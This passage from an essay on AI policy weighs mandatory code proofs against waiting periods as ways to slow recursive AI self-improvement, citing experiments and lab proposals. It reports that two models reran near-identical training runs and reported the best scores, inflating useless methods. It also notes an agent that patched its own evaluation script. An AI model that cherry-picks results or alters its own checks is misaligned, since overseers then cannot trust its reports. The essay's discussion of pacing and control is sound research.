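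Other research gives some support to Chlipala's view. Chen and colleagues observe that systems improve themselves most where feedback is strongest, and they rank formal verifiers as the strongest source of feedback. A proof requirement would make laboratories write many more specifications, which agents could train on, so it could speed up the recursive improvement that its supporters hope to slow. However, Chen and colleagues point out that better verification doesn't help anyone choose what is worth evaluating.

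### Whether correct code is the bottleneck

For many improvements to AI systems, the slow step is finding out whether a change helps. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a Weco AI system in which one agent rewrites another's code. The rewritten agent works on AI research tasks with a fixed budget, and AIDE² grades its solutions on data the agent never sees. If the grade beats the previous best, the new version becomes the starting point for the next rewrite. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AIDE² relies on measurement and requires no proofs.

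In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The final agent matched or beat the staff's agent on four outside benchmarks. One of them, a weather-forecasting task, was unlike any task used to select the rewrites.

Proofs would have contributed little to the accepted changes. One change made the agent alternate between several strategies instead of always building on its highest-scoring solution. Another replaced the full history of past attempts with a short summary, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. A proof could establish that the prompt never exceeds a certain length, but not that shorter prompts lead to better research. Proofs would also have caused little delay. The system tried a rewrite about every two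 hours, and evaluating one took far more resources than proposing it. If each rewrite had needed a ten-minute proof, the whole run would have taken about 9% longer.

Correct evaluation code mattered more. In one task, the scoring script crashed on every test case if any one failed, and the final agent included a patch for this. A proof that the script scores each case separately would have prevented the fault. A laboratory should probably not leave such repairs to the agent, because an agent that can repair its own evaluation can presumably also weaken it.

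Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an improved agent is better at producing further improvements, which is necessary for recursive improvement to accelerate. They ran the loop three times with an agent from the middle of the run doing the rewriting, and three times with the staff's agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the staff's. The improved agent seemed to get near its final grade sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs each were too few to settle the question, and more would have been too expensive. The grades are also noisy, so the system may accept a rewrite that got a good grade by luck, and a proof about the rewrite's code wouldn't prevent that.

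Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a harder task that required a new idea (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better method of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't help.

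Both models also reran nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores, which can make a useless method look like an improvement. If such a method's scores are normally distributed around the baseline, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the baseline on average. A proof that the training code is correct wouldn't help, because no bug is involved. A proved evaluation program that recorded every run and reported the average would remove the advantage of rerunning, and would save researchers from looking for such tricks by hand.

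Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data still fell short of it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. If some of those failures came from faulty implementations, a proof that the code computes the published formula could speed up implementation.

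### Algorithms and the scale of experiments

How much research code matters depends partly on how much progress comes from better algorithms and how much from more computing. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, although computing remains extremely important to research. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

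Better algorithms reach the pipeline as code, so a rule that delayed all new code would delay the main source of progress. But researchers also have to test each algorithm, and small experiments may not show whether it works. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Davidson doubts that this scale dependence will hold back AI-driven research much overall. For a single idea that needs a large trial, though, coding may be only 2% of the cycle. Tripling the coding time would then lengthen the cycle by 4%, and eliminating coding time would shorten it by 2%.

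### Finding solutions faster and accepting more of them

When an agent solves more tasks after an update, it may have become better at finding solutions that its checker would always have accepted, or its checker may now accept more solutions. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) separates these two explanations with an experiment on very small programs. Each program takes four or eight true-or-false inputs and combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one answer remains. Each combination uses AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one input is true). The search has to find the operations that produce a given table of answers.

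Lu compared two ways of searching. The first tries every permitted program in order. The second keeps each counterexample that the verifier returns and skips any later program that gets it wrong. With eight inputs and seven free choices of operation, there are $3^7 = 2{,}187$ programs. The first search called the verifier 1,094 times on average, and the second called it 10.42 times. Both eventually solved the same problems.

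Widening is different. With four inputs, suppose the last step must be AND and an agent may change only the first two. Then no program can compute

$$(v_1 \land v_2) \lor (v_3 \land v_4).$$

This formula is true when $v_1$ and $v_2$ are true and the other two are false. But AND, OR and XOR all turn two false inputs into false, so the second half is false and the final AND is too. A better search wouldn't help. If the agent may also change the final AND to OR, the problem is easy to solve.

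If kernels required proofs, counterexamples from failed proofs could help agents find a faster version of today's attention. However, if the rule accepts only kernels that match the existing attention program, agents can't introduce a form of attention that computes something else until people approve a new specification. People could therefore let agents optimise freely within fixed specifications and still control changes to what the model computes. This control is useful only if people can judge a new form of attention, which still requires experiments.

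The experiment covers 36,864 paired runs, but its setting is narrow. It involves no neural network, and each problem comes with a complete table of right answers. Lu also counts only calls to the verifier. The faster search still has to look at the candidates it skips, so a hundredfold reduction in calls doesn't mean a hundredfold reduction in computation.

### If only some laboratories comply

Suppose two laboratories work at the same speed and one is three months ahead. If the leader adopts a rule that makes its cycles 1.4 times as long, it makes about 71% as much progress as its rival each month, and the rival catches up after 10.5 months. If the rule lengthens cycles by only 2%, as a narrow rule might, the lead lasts almost 13 years. A laboratory could therefore adopt the narrow rule on its own without losing much of its lead, but a rule for all code that slowed its work substantially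 would need to apply to its rivals too.

If adoption were voluntary, laboratories would probably use proofs where they save time, as with kernels, and skip them where they cause delay. That would speed up research and give people no extra time to study each new system. Published proofs could also help rivals. Chlipala notes that a team borrowing a competitor's idea now needs an expert to check it, whereas anyone can recheck a proof.

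International competition makes slowing down harder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for slowing down but opposes a pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. That is much longer than the United States' lead over China, so Lifland thinks it would probably require an international agreement. Agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters may be hard to enforce if strong models need relatively little computing, a worry that backslashN (2026) raises about Anthropic's figures in *backslashN's Shortform*.

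### An explicit waiting period

A government that wants to slow recursive improvement can do so directly. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days far too short.

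Unlike the delay from proofs, a fixed wait doesn't shrink as AI gets better at writing proofs, and it causes a proportionally larger slowdown as research speeds up. If all work stopped during a 60-day wait, a model generation that normally took 180 days would take a third longer, and one that normally took 30 days would take three times as long.

In practice, researchers would carry on during a wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so the delays would be short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The two estimates aren't independent,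 because both use modelling by the AI Futures Project, which published Lifland's essay.

If a proof requirement kept $s$ at 0.2 and $k$ at 3, work that now takes two years would take almost ten months longer. That is more than twice the delay Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait. If better provers lowered $k$ to 1.1, the extra time would be only about two weeks. The size of the delay would depend on how fast AI improves at writing proofs, which regulators can't control.

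Other proposals would also slow research, but without requiring proofs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Laboratories would not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. This would tie the delay to progress on safety, although Kaplan points out that pretraining loss leaves out what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) instead proposes limiting the computing that companies use to improve capabilities. It treats activities that need little computing as negligible, so the limit would largely ignore the small scripts that make a universal proof requirement burdensome.

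A waiting period is also easier to check than a rule about all code. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a company file a hash of a model's weights with an auditor. The company could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The auditor would need to know which models count as more capable and which version is in use, but would not have to read any code.

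A waiting period could slow recursive improvement, but it wouldn't confine the model while people test it. A laboratory could therefore also require proofs for its isolation and access programs. The adoption gate could enforce both rules by refusing any version until its waiting period was over.
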